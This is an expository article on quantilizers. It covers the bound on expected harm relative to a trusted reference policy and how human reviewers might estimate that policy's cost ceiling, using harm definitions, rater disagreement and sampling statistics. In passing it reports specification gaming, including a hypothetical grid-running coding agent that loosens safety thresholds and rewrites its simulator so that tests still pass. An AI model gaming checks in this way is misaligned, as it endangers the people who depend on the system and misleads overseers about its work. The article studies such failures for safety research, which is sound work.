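# Judging the expected harm of a reference policy when the true cost function is unknown

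## What a quantilizer guarantees and what it assumes

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent whose designers can only give it an incomplete score for ranking its actions. It starts from a distribution over actions that people already have some reason to trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and picks at random from that fraction, whereas a maximizer takes the highest-scoring action available. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in 2015 and presented a workshop paper on it in 2016. Its main attraction is a mathematical limit on how much more harm a quantilizer does, on average, than the trusted distribution would. The limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. The limit is useful only if the trusted distribution itself does little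 harm, and it is not obvious how people could establish that when nobody can fully describe what counts as harm.

### Why maximizing an incomplete score does damage

Taylor et al. (2016), a survey of open problems in AI alignment, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how optimizing an incomplete objective can cause harm. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's workshop paper, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

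Small cases of this are common. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several, including a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to hit a single boost instead of finishing the race. That behavior was harmless, and most recorded cases are about as benign.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a more capable agent does worse. Their agent knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed objective defined over outcomes. To keep it safe, the designer would have to put a prohibitive amount of information about human preferences into the objective, while random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In their hypothetical example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is scored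 on outages and passed simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another, which the paper relaxes only for clusters of outcomes that share one value. The paper also proves that even a poor objective can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent stays close enough to that behaviour. Quantilization also keeps the agent close to a reference behaviour, with a limit that is simpler to state.

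### The definition, with ten actions

The definition involves three objects. The reference policy γ, also called the base distribution, is the trusted distribution over actions. The proxy utility U is the written-down score. The true cost c(a) is the harm action a actually does, relative to some baseline such as doing nothing. It is never negative, and nobody has specified it.

A quantilizer with parameter q ranks actions by the proxy utility U, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under the reference policy γ reaches q, and draws one of them in proportion to its probability under γ. If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. For example, if ten trading plans each have probability 0.1 under γ, and their proxy utilities run from 10 for the most profitable down to 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps the two best plans and picks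 each with probability 0.5. At q = 1 the agent imitates the reference policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches maximizing U among the actions that the reference policy can produce.

Real action spaces are far too large to sort, but an agent can get the same effect by sampling. For q = 0.01, it could draw 1,000 actions from γ, score them all, and choose at random among the best ten. An action with probability γ(a) under γ appears on average 1,000 × γ(a) times in the draws. It therefore fills on average at most that many of the ten places, and the agent picks it with probability at most 100 × γ(a). When q is very small, the agent has to draw and score many more actions. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page for forum posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

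### The guarantee and its converse

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The guarantee takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)·c(a)/q = E_γ[c]/q

The upper line follows from the definition, since the quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q and discards the rest. Multiplying by the cost and summing over all actions gives the lower line. The quantilizer's expected true cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01.

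Suppose the most profitable of the ten trading plans would cause a crash with a cost of 10, and the other nine are harmless. The reference policy then has an expected cost of 1. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks the bad plan half the time, so its expected cost is 5, which is exactly the limit. If the least profitable plan caused the crash instead, the quantilizer would never pick it. The derivation does not depend on which actions are harmful, so even an adversary who knew U and q and placed all the harm on the best-scoring actions could not raise the quantilizer's expected cost above 1/q times that of the reference policy.

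The derivation needs the cost c to be non-negative. Suppose the highest-scoring plan does hidden harm of 10 and the lowest-scoring plan does hidden good of 10. These cancel under the reference policy, so its expected cost is zero. The quantilizer drops the lowest-scoring plan and picks the highest-scoring one half the time, so its expected cost is 5, which exceeds any multiple of the reference policy's expected cost. Carey shows that if the part of the designer's wishes that the score leaves out can only count against an action, quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee. If that part can count without limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee.

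The limit also applies only to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions a hundred times as likely as it was under γ. The expected cost of a harm that arises only from that pair can then rise a hundredfold, though the limit stays at tenfold if the total cost is the sum of the two actions' costs. MIRI accordingly lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

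Any policy that offers the same protection must take each action with at most 1/q times its probability under γ. Taylor showed this in her first post on quantilizers, which GreaterWrong dates to September 2015. Suppose a policy P has an expected cost of at most E_γ[c]/q for every non-negative cost function c. For any action b that γ can produce, consider the cost function that equals 1/γ(b) on b and zero everywhere else. Its expected value is 1 under γ and P(b)/γ(b) under P, so the bound requires P(b) ≤ γ(b)/q. If γ never produces b, a cost function that is positive only on b has an expected value of zero under γ, so P must never take b either.

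So any policy with this guarantee has to respect the 1/q limit on each action. The quantilizer gets the most proxy utility under that limit by giving actions their maximum allowed probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to one. Looser ways of staying near a reference policy do not provide the guarantee. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version during later training. If the rule limits only the average difference between the two, a rare action can still become thousands of times as likely as before, and under some cost function all the harm comes from that action. Carey makes the related point that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human demonstrations settles on a single action. In a continuous space, any single action has probability zero under γ, so the agent's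 possible loss has no limit.

### The missing premise

The theorem bounds a quantilizer's expected cost relative to the reference policy's expected cost, E_γ[c], but doesn't give a value for E_γ[c]. With q = 0.01, the theorem holds both when E_γ[c] is 0.000001 and the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.0001, and when E_γ[c] is 50 and the quantilizer's expected cost may reach 5,000.

An absolute limit requires the further premise that the expected true cost of the reference policy is at most some number k, the cost ceiling. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most k/q. Taylor put the premise in this form in a second post, in January 2016, which treats the proxy utility as an estimate of true utility whose average error under γ is at most k. Carey has a version for human demonstrations, in which a teacher may leave things out of the stated goal but must then demonstrate them well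 enough to keep the average hidden loss below k.

The guarantee divides the reference policy's expected cost by q, so when q is small, the reference policy must be much safer than the quantilizer needs to be. Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the reference policy causes one with probability at most 0.001. With q = 0.01, the guarantee allows the quantilizer an expected cost of 0.1, or a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. To guarantee that the quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most 0.001, the reference policy's chance would have to be at most 0.00001.

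Raising q helps only if the reference policy is already fairly good at the task. Taylor et al. call this the main problem with quantilizers: a random action from the top 1% should probably solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution should still be safe. If only one in 10,000 actions from γ solves the task, the quantilizer needs a q of about 0.0001 to solve it reliably, which makes the multiplier about 10,000.

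The designers need to know k to choose q. If proxy utility U and true cost c are measured in the same units in the trading example, the true value of a plan is U − c. A quantilizer can then guarantee a value equal to its average proxy utility minus k/q. The table gives this guaranteed value for two cost ceilings.

| q | Average proxy utility | Guaranteed value if k = 0.2 | Guaranteed value if k = 2 |
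|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 (only the best plan) | 10 | 8 | −10 |

With k = 0.2, the best choice is q = 0.2. With k = 2, q = 0.2 has a negative guarantee, so a cautious designer would rather leave the agent switched off than use it, and the best choice is q = 0.6. *MONA* (2025), a paper on agents that exploit flaws in their reward, lists possible remedies and their weaknesses. For quantilization, the listed weakness is that it is "hard to assess" what is good enough. Part of that difficulty is that choosing q well requires a value for k.

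### Checking the premise

The guarantee is appealing because its proof requires no knowledge of c, but it loses some of that appeal when checking that E_γ[c] is at most k requires knowing c. The designers cannot write c down to make this check. If they could, they would subtract it from U, maximize the difference, and have no use for a quantilizer.

Experiments can hide this problem because the experimenter can invent the true cost. Carey did so in the Atari game Video Pinball, with the game score as the proxy and the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely, as the hidden cost. In this game and in two simulated control tasks, an agent trained to maximize the proxy earned a high proxy reward but did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. They did less well against plain imitation of human play. A quantilizer with q = 0.01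 clearly beat imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the theorem applies, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey had trained them on a limited set of recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. Carey could compute the hidden cost in each run, having written the rule for it, but a designer who wants to deploy a quantilizer on a real task has no such rule.

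The premise concerns only the average of c over actions drawn from γ, which people can estimate from a sample without knowing the whole function. The usual approach is therefore to draw a few hundred or a few thousand actions from the reference policy, have people judge how much harm each would do, and average their answers. This relies on people being better at judging particular cases than at writing a general rule. Developers already rely on something similar when they fit a reward model to human choices between pairs of outputs, a practice that Marklund and colleagues describe as common.

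Reviewing draws from γ also lets people avoid some of the hardest examples. In a discussion of how machines learn concepts, Taylor et al. warn that people may find "weird" examples difficult to judge correctly, and a reference policy built from ordinary human behaviour should produce few of those. It may still produce some, and a ceiling as low as 0.00001 leaves very little room for misjudging them. In any case, the premise is about the true cost c, while reviewers supply the judged cost h, the harm they assign to an action after examining it.

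## What reviewers are asked to measure

Even a reviewer who knows all the facts about an action can report the wrong number, because the question "is this action harmful?" does not specify what to compare the action with, whether its good effects offset its bad ones, how to count severity, or whose values to apply. Each of these choices can change the reference policy's expected cost, and therefore the cost ceiling k.

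The guarantee holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designers have to make these choices themselves. They need to pick a definition of cost under which a small expected cost would be worth having, and then ask reviewers a question that matches it.

### The baseline

Taylor suggested a definition in her first post on quantilizers. Let V be the true utility function, which covers everything people care about, and let W be the uncertain state of the world. The cost of action a is then

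c(a) = max{0, E[V(do nothing, W)] − E[V(a, W)]}

An action's cost is the true utility people should expect to lose if the agent takes it instead of doing nothing. An action that is no worse than doing nothing has a cost of zero, so the cost is never negative, as the proof requires.

"Doing nothing" is less clear for an agent in the middle of a task than for a trading agent that sits idle between trades. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. An alert would give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to respond, but the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries, so Taylor's formula gives the swerve a cost of zero. Bob claims that the car harmed him, because with an alert he would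 have avoided any injury. A reviewer who accepts Bob's comparison would give the swerve a positive cost.

Doing nothing can be harmful. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a doctor who ignores clinical guidelines and leaves a patient untreated, and the patient dies. The doctor's inaction causes no harm by definition if the default action is doing nothing, but it has a positive expected harm if the default is the treatment in the guidelines. Richens and colleagues require the user to supply the default action and offer no general method for choosing it. They regard "was this harmful?" as ambiguous unless the default is specified, much like asking whether a treatment is effective without saying what the alternative is.

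The reviewers' instructions have to name the baseline. For an agent that runs an electricity grid, "doing nothing" could mean leaving the settings alone for a minute, handing control to an operator, or switching off for good. The reference policy itself would be a poor baseline. Asking how much worse an action is than what a person would usually do measures only how far some actions fall below the policy's own average, so a reference policy whose actions were all equally disastrous would have an expected cost of zero.

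Reviewers also need to know whether to count what other people would have done. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost the clubs even if Alice had done nothing, yet most people would say that Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues get this verdict by leaving out the effect of Alice's action on Eve. They think that effect should count in a case with the same causal structure, where Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Taylor's formula always counts such effects. Reviewers who go by intuition will probably count them only in some cases.

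### Averaging before or after the comparison

Even with a fixed baseline, the order of the calculation matters. Taylor's formula averages over all possible outcomes and then compares the result with doing nothing. For each possible outcome, Richens and colleagues calculate how much better off the person would have been under the default action, count any such improvement as harm, and then average. For the same baseline, their figure is never smaller than Taylor's.

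Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but they say that doctors systematically prefer the first because it kills nobody who would have lived without treatment.

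Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), gives different figures for the same treatments. Its definition measures harm relative to a default level of utility and compares all the available actions at once. It therefore counts patients who die after treatment 1 but would have been cured by treatment 2.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
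| Cost by Taylor's formula, against no treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Patients harmed, by Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, by Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

The default level also affects which option is judged more harmful. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient. If the default is full health, the medication's harm is 0.5 and the surgery's expected harm is p. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery's expected harm is 0.5p.

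Comparing outcome by outcome captures something that doctors care about, but it is harder to check. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it depends on how the same person would fare under both actions, while the data include only the outcome of the action that person received. They assume a correlation between the two outcomes and recommend varying it to see how much the conclusions change. Taylor's formula needs only the average outcome of each action, which an experiment can estimate.

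The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved notions. The quantilizer's designers can leave that dispute unresolved as long as they have one non-negative function that stays fixed throughout the review and some reason to think people would be satisfied if its average were small.

### Gross and net harm

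Suppose 5% of the reference policy's actions do harm of 10 compared with doing nothing, another 5% do good of 10, and the other 90% make no difference. The net harm is zero, so a reviewer asked whether the policy does more harm than good would correctly say no. The gross cost counts every action that isn't harmful as zero, so it is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

Now suppose the top tenth of actions by proxy utility contains every harmful action and none of the good ones. Half of that tenth is harmful, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 5 on average, which is the gross cost divided by q. A reviewer using the net figure would have expected no loss.

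Reviewers have to set each action's cost at zero or above before averaging, so that gains don't cancel out harms. People usually judge a policy by its overall record instead, as when they call a trader good because the year ended in profit. That record isn't enough here because a quantilizer based on the trader can make the bad days up to 1/q times as common without keeping any of the good ones.

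The theorem allows reviewers to offset harm with good within a single action, so they may give an action that does good of 10 and harm of 3 a cost of zero. It is less clear that they should when the good and the harm go to different people. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kidnap a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. If the five lives offset his, the action's cost is zero. If reviewers compare each person with their current health, the action harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

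A similar question arises about the effects that the proxy utility already counts. A trading plan that earns 10 and does 8 in damage that the proxy utility ignores is still better than doing nothing, so its cost under Taylor's formula is zero. But its true value is 8 below its proxy utility, and this shortfall is the relevant cost if the designers want to guarantee a true value equal to the average proxy utility minus k/q. Taylor's formula is enough if they only want to limit how much worse than inaction the agent will be on average.

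### The range of hidden effects

Carey's theorems concern the shortfall. They assume that the hidden part of an action's value averages at least −k over human demonstrations. This is a net average, so hidden good in some actions can offset hidden harm in others. The guarantee this assumption provides depends on how large the hidden good and the hidden harm can each be.

If no action does hidden good of more than b, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its average performance is at least

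average proxy utility − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

The formula holds because b minus the hidden part is never negative, so it can serve as a cost. Its average under the reference policy is at most k + b, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (k + b)/q, and rearranging gives the formula. When b = 0, the last term vanishes and the original guarantee remains.

When b is above zero, the last term can be very large. For example, the score might leave out all the effects of the policy with 5% harmful and 5% good actions. Reviewers who know only that the net harm is zero and that no action does more than 10 of hidden good have k = 0 and b = 10. With q = 0.1, they can promise only that the average hidden loss will be at most 90. A policy with the same net harm could reach 90 if one action, with probability 0.1, did hidden harm of 90 and all the others did hidden good of 10. Reviewers who had measured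 the gross harm of 0.5 could promise a loss of at most 5.

If hidden harm has a limit but hidden good does not, Carey finds that either maximizing or imitating has the best guarantee, and quantilizing never beats the better of the two. In the example of the ten trading plans, with proxy utilities from 1 to 10, suppose no plan can do more than 3 of hidden harm. The highest-scoring plan is then worth at least 7, while imitation with k = 0.2 guarantees only 5.3, so maximizing is better. If a plan could do hidden harm of 20, maximizing would guarantee only −10, and imitating would be better. In this case, the designers need reviewers to tell them the worst harm that any available action could do. Sampling from the reference policy is a poor way to find this out, since the worst action may be one that people hardly ever take.

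If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, reviewers could measure the net average perfectly and it would still give no protection to an agent that takes even one action slightly more often than the reference policy does.

A ceiling on gross cost works in all of these cases, because the hidden part of an action is never worse than minus its gross cost. But it ignores hidden good, so k may be much larger than the net figure. Designers who want to use a q below 1 should still ask for gross harm, unless they have good evidence that hidden good is small.

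### Remote effects of ordinary actions

Gross cost may be very large even for a policy that looks harmless. In the same post, Taylor worried that most ordinary actions might turn out either very good or very bad through long chains of consequences, and that a sufficiently intelligent system might be able to predict which. The reference policy would then have a high expected cost, cancelled by an equally high expected benefit, but a quantilizer might keep most of the cost and lose the benefit. MIRI's list of cases that quantilizers handle poorly also includes reference policies whose ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

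Suppose that remote effects make half of all ordinary actions 1,000 better than doing nothing and the other half 1,000 worse. The gross cost is 500, so for q = 0.01 the limit on the quantilizer's expected cost is 50,000. This limit is useless because no single action can do more than 1,000 of harm. More careful reviewing would not help, because the gross cost really is 500.

The result of Taylor's formula depends heavily on whose expectations go into it. A reviewer who cannot foresee an action's remote effects has no reason to think them bad rather than good, so the possible good and bad effects cancel within the action, and its expected cost is zero. For someone who could foresee those effects, half the actions would each have a cost of 1,000.

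The reviewer's estimate of zero is reasonable as long as the ranking by proxy utility is unrelated to remote effects. The top 1% of actions then has about the same mix of good and bad remote effects as the rest, so they still cancel on average. If the agent can predict remote effects and the proxy favours actions with bad ones, the estimate is badly wrong. Taylor left open how serious this is in practice. Ignoring effects that reviewers can't foresee seems safe when the agent can't foresee them either, but less safe when it can. Harm that arises only from many actions together is a separate problem.

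### Severity

Expected cost depends on how much each action costs, which yes-or-no labels don't record. When reviewers label 1% of a policy's actions harmful, its expected cost is 0.01 if each of those actions costs 1, but 10 if each costs 1,000. The share of harmful actions is enough only when every harm that matters has the same cost, as when the designers care about a single kind of catastrophe.

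Li and colleagues separate the harm rate, which is how often an action leaves someone worse off than the reference action would, from the harm value, which is how much they lose. In their example, four patients each choose twice between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would in half of the cases. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives 29 and reduces the harm rate to a quarter. A lower rate does not show how large the remaining harms are, and k depends on both the rate and the size of the harms.

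Developers increasingly ask for ratings on a scale instead. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) study how people use such scales. They assume that each item has a true severity, which nobody can observe directly and each rater perceives differently. Some raters use only the two ends of the scale, and others give nearly everything the same few scores. Mishra and colleagues therefore test whether a rater's higher scores go with a higher chance of a violation, and whether the rater separates violations from other items. They use labels from trained raters or the scores of the rest of the crowd in place of the true severity.

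Even a rater who does perfectly on both tests only ranks actions by harm. Suppose reviewers use a scale from 0 to 4. Under one policy, 10% of actions score 2 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.2. Under another, 2% score 4 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.08. The second policy has the lower average score, but if a score of 2 stands for a cost of 1 and a score of 4 for a cost of 1,000, its expected cost is 20, compared with 0.1 for the first. Somebody therefore has to assign a cost to each score. This means writing down a small part of the true cost function, but assigning costs to five levels of harm is much easier than specifying the cost of every action.

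Reviewers also have to combine severity with probability, since one action can have many possible outcomes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car traveling at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance per trip of killing the driver, and one traveling at 80% of the limit has half that chance. They set the utility of death at −1,000,000, of a quick safe trip at 1, and of a slower safe trip at 0.9. If the default is a quick safe trip, the faster car does expected harm of about 0.5 per trip, counting only deaths that the slower speed would have prevented. The slower car does about 0.1. Most people in the example still prefer the faster car after hearing these risks. Beckers and colleagues explain this by treating the tiny probabilities as zero, so the faster car's harm falls to zero and the slower car's stays at 0.1.

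They suspect such discounting may partly express a real preference, because people accept higher risks from everyday activities. If reviewers do the same, they will give many ordinary actions a cost of zero, and a reference policy built from human behaviour consists largely of such actions. Asking reviewers for severity and probability separately would at least show when a zero comes from discounting.

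### Reviewers with different values

Some disagreements would remain even if every reviewer knew the facts and used the same scale. Beckers and colleagues mention a doctor who euthanizes a patient in great pain. People may agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the doctor does harm, because they judge it against different defaults.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked for such disagreement among experts. Three certified psychiatrists each rated the same 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health, scoring eight factors with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they hardly agree, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists agreed least on replies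 about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and most on replies about attention-deficit disorder. Some consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

In interviews, one of the three psychiatrists put safety first, one put keeping the patient engaged first, and one emphasized the patient's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of their ratings is an "arithmetic compromise" and that a larger pool of raters would not remove the disagreement. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is, and they rated single replies without the history they would have with a real patient. Still, the study shows that training and a shared rubric do not guarantee that raters will judge harm the same way.

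The wording of the question affects whose values reviewers report. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people answered two five-point questions about AI-generated images: how harmful they found the image, and how harmful others would find it. Ratings differed significantly between ethnic groups and, more weakly, between age groups. Differences between groups were generally smaller on the question about others. Asking about others may therefore make reviewers' ratings more similar without changing their values.

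Other apparent disagreements do not affect the cost. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models of how different demographic groups label chatbot conversations. Some rules unique to one group predicted where it would disagree with others, but some led to the same labels that the other groups reached by different rules.

Where values really differ, the designers have to decide how to combine the judged costs. They can average them across groups. They can use the expected cost for the worst-off group, the one for which the reference policy's expected cost is highest. Or they can give each group a veto by counting every action at the highest cost any group assigns to it. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and a group that objects to an action assigns it a cost of 10.

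| Objections | Average | Worst-off group | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group objects to 1% of actions | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each group objects to a different 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the first row, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only from the actions that the one group objects to. The average loss across groups would then stay within the average-based limit of 3.3, but the objecting group would lose 10. The limit for the worst-off group is 10, which matches that group's loss. Beckers and colleagues propose an intermediate approach that adds up the harm to individuals and applies a penalty if the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount.

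A veto protects every group, but the q needed to keep its limit low rises quickly. In the second row, it gives a limit of 30 for q = 0.01, although no group assigns any action a cost above 10. To bring the limit down to 10, the designers would have to raise q to 0.03, and raise it further for each additional group with its own objections.

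## How errors in review enter the guarantee

Once the designers have fixed a baseline, a severity scale and a way of combining different people's values, every action has a definite true cost. Reviewers can still misjudge that cost, either by skimming past a dangerous step in a trading plan or by reading the step carefully without knowing it is dangerous. A quantilizer can choose these misjudged plans up to 1/q times as often as the reference policy would.

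### Judged cost and missed cost

For each action a, reviewers report a judged cost h(a), which is never negative. The missed cost m(a) is the part of the true cost above it: c(a) − h(a) if they rated the action too low, and zero otherwise. Adding the missed cost to the judged cost gives exactly the true cost of an underrated action, and more than the true cost of an overrated one. Therefore

c(a) ≤ h(a) + m(a)

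E_Q[c] ≤ E_Q[h] + E_Q[m] ≤ (E_γ[h] + E_γ[m])/q

The lower line applies the quantilizer's guarantee to h and m separately, since neither is negative. This derivation and the worked figures below are the author's own arithmetic, except for figures attributed to a named source.

Designers can estimate E_γ[h] by drawing actions from γ and averaging the reviewers' ratings. Four times as many draws halve the typical error of the estimate. More draws don't reduce E_γ[m] or help designers estimate it, because the ratings contain no information about the harm that reviewers overlooked.

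Reviewers who flag harmless actions err on the safe side, because designers end up with a higher ceiling than they need. Designers can correct for these false alarms if they know how common they are. The example below assumes there are none. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio surveillance in Nigeria, makes the same assumption, on the grounds that investigators follow up every positive result to complete confirmation.

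### How many clean reviews the target requires

Suppose there is only one kind of harm, and it has a cost of 1. The designers use q = 0.01 and want the quantilizer's expected cost to be at most 0.01, which is a one-in-a-hundred chance of harm. The reference policy's expected cost must then be at most 0.0001, so no more than one in 10,000 of its actions may be harmful. The designers get this limit by multiplying their target by q, whereas the researchers in the polio study had no firm evidence for the infection level they needed to rule out and chose a cautious one.

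If a share p of the reference policy's actions is harmful and reviewers catch every harmful action they see, the chance that they flag none of n independent draws from γ is (1 − p)^n. When they flag none, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with small medical trials, gives the exact solution as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Researchers who study the side effects of drugs call this approximation the rule of three.

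| Clean reviews | Upper limit on the share of harmful actions | Expected cost the guarantee permits at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The designers therefore need 30,000 clean reviews. With 300, their upper bound on the expected cost is 1, which would mean certain harm, so they can't rule anything out.

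The limits in the table are not estimates of how common harm is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that regulators want companies to use the rule of three when they assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in trials. The assigned frequency may therefore be higher than the real one. A reference policy with 300 clean reviews may likewise be harmless, but the designers have no grounds to rely on that.

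A policy can also meet the ceiling and still fail the check. If one in 20,000 of its actions is harmful, which is half the permitted rate, 30,000 draws contain 1.5 harmful actions on average, and the chance of drawing none is 22%. At one in 100,000, that chance rises to 74%. A single flag therefore doesn't prove that the policy exceeds the ceiling. Similarly, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* explains that if every test in a disease survey is negative, investigators can conclude with known confidence that prevalence is below their threshold, but a positive test doesn't allow them to conclude that it is above.

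Designers can allow for one flag by reviewing more actions. The 95% limit after a single flag is about 4.74/n for n reviews, so they would need about 47,400 reviews. They have to choose the number of reviews in advance. If they stop at 30,000 when there are no flags and continue to 47,400 when there is one, a policy exactly at the ceiling passes about 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

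### Reviewers who miss some harm

Real reviewers have a sensitivity below 1, meaning that they flag only some of the harmful actions they see. Veterinarians and epidemiologists have the same problem with tests that miss some infections. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the chance that a randomly chosen individual tests positive as

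p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If reviewers never raise false alarms, specificity is 1 and the second part is zero, so they flag each draw from γ with probability p × sensitivity. If their sensitivity is 0.3 and they flag nothing in n draws, the designers know that 0.3p is at most about 3/n, so p is at most about 10/n. The designers therefore need about 100,000 draws without a flag to reach the ceiling of 0.0001.

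With 100,000 clean reviews, the limit on the average judged cost is 0.00003. Reviewers who catch three harmful actions in every ten miss seven, so the average missed cost is at most 0.00007, which brings the limit on the total to 0.0001. The designers haven't observed any of the missed cost. They infer its limit from the sensitivity of 0.3, which they must measure separately on actions whose harm they already know. If the true sensitivity is 0.1, the same clean reviews support a total limit of 0.0003, and the quantilizer's expected cost could be 0.03, three times the target.

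When harm is rare, a reviewer can have high accuracy but low sensitivity. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but removed only a third of the toxic comments. At the ceiling of one harmful action in 10,000, a reviewer who approved every action unread would be 99.99% accurate.

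### Harm that never produces a flag

Dividing by sensitivity works only if reviewers have some chance of flagging harmful actions, and in a blind spot they have none. Suppose reviewers always miss a type of harm that occurs in one in 2,000 (0.0005) of the reference policy's actions. In 100,000 draws, they see about 50 of these actions and pass them all, so the designers conclude that the policy meets its expected-cost ceiling of 0.0001. The policy's expected cost is actually at least five times that ceiling, and under the guarantee, the quantilizer's expected cost from the blind spot alone could be as high as 0.05.

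If reviewers catch every other kind of harm, a larger sample lowers the designers' figure but always leaves it 0.05 below the correct one:

| Clean reviews | Limit the designers calculate | Limit including the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were, when a trial reports no harmful events. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but not for the thoroughness of detection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* observes that certainty would require a perfect test on every individual in the population. If the test has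 a blind spot for the infection, testing every individual still won't detect it.

Designers who knew that a blind spot's prevalence was at most 0.0005 could compensate by choosing a larger q. With 30,000 clean reviews to cover other harms, they would need a q of at least (0.0001 + 0.0005)/0.01 = 0.06. The agent would then choose from the top 6% of actions instead of the top 1%, and would do its task less well. But the designers could not get the 0.0005 limit from the reviews, because the reviews would look the same if the blind spot were ten times as large.

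### How far selection multiplies the missed harm

An expected cost of 0.05 is the worst that the blind spot can do at this q. The actual figure depends on where the blind-spot actions fall in the ranking by proxy utility. Let s be the share of the reference policy's missed cost that lies in the top fraction q. The quantilizer keeps that share, discards the rest, and multiplies what it keeps by 1/q:

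E_Q[m] = s × E_γ[m]/q

| Share of the missed cost in the top 1% | Multiplier | Quantilizer's expected missed cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% (unrelated to proxy utility) | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.025 |
| All | 100 | 0.05 |

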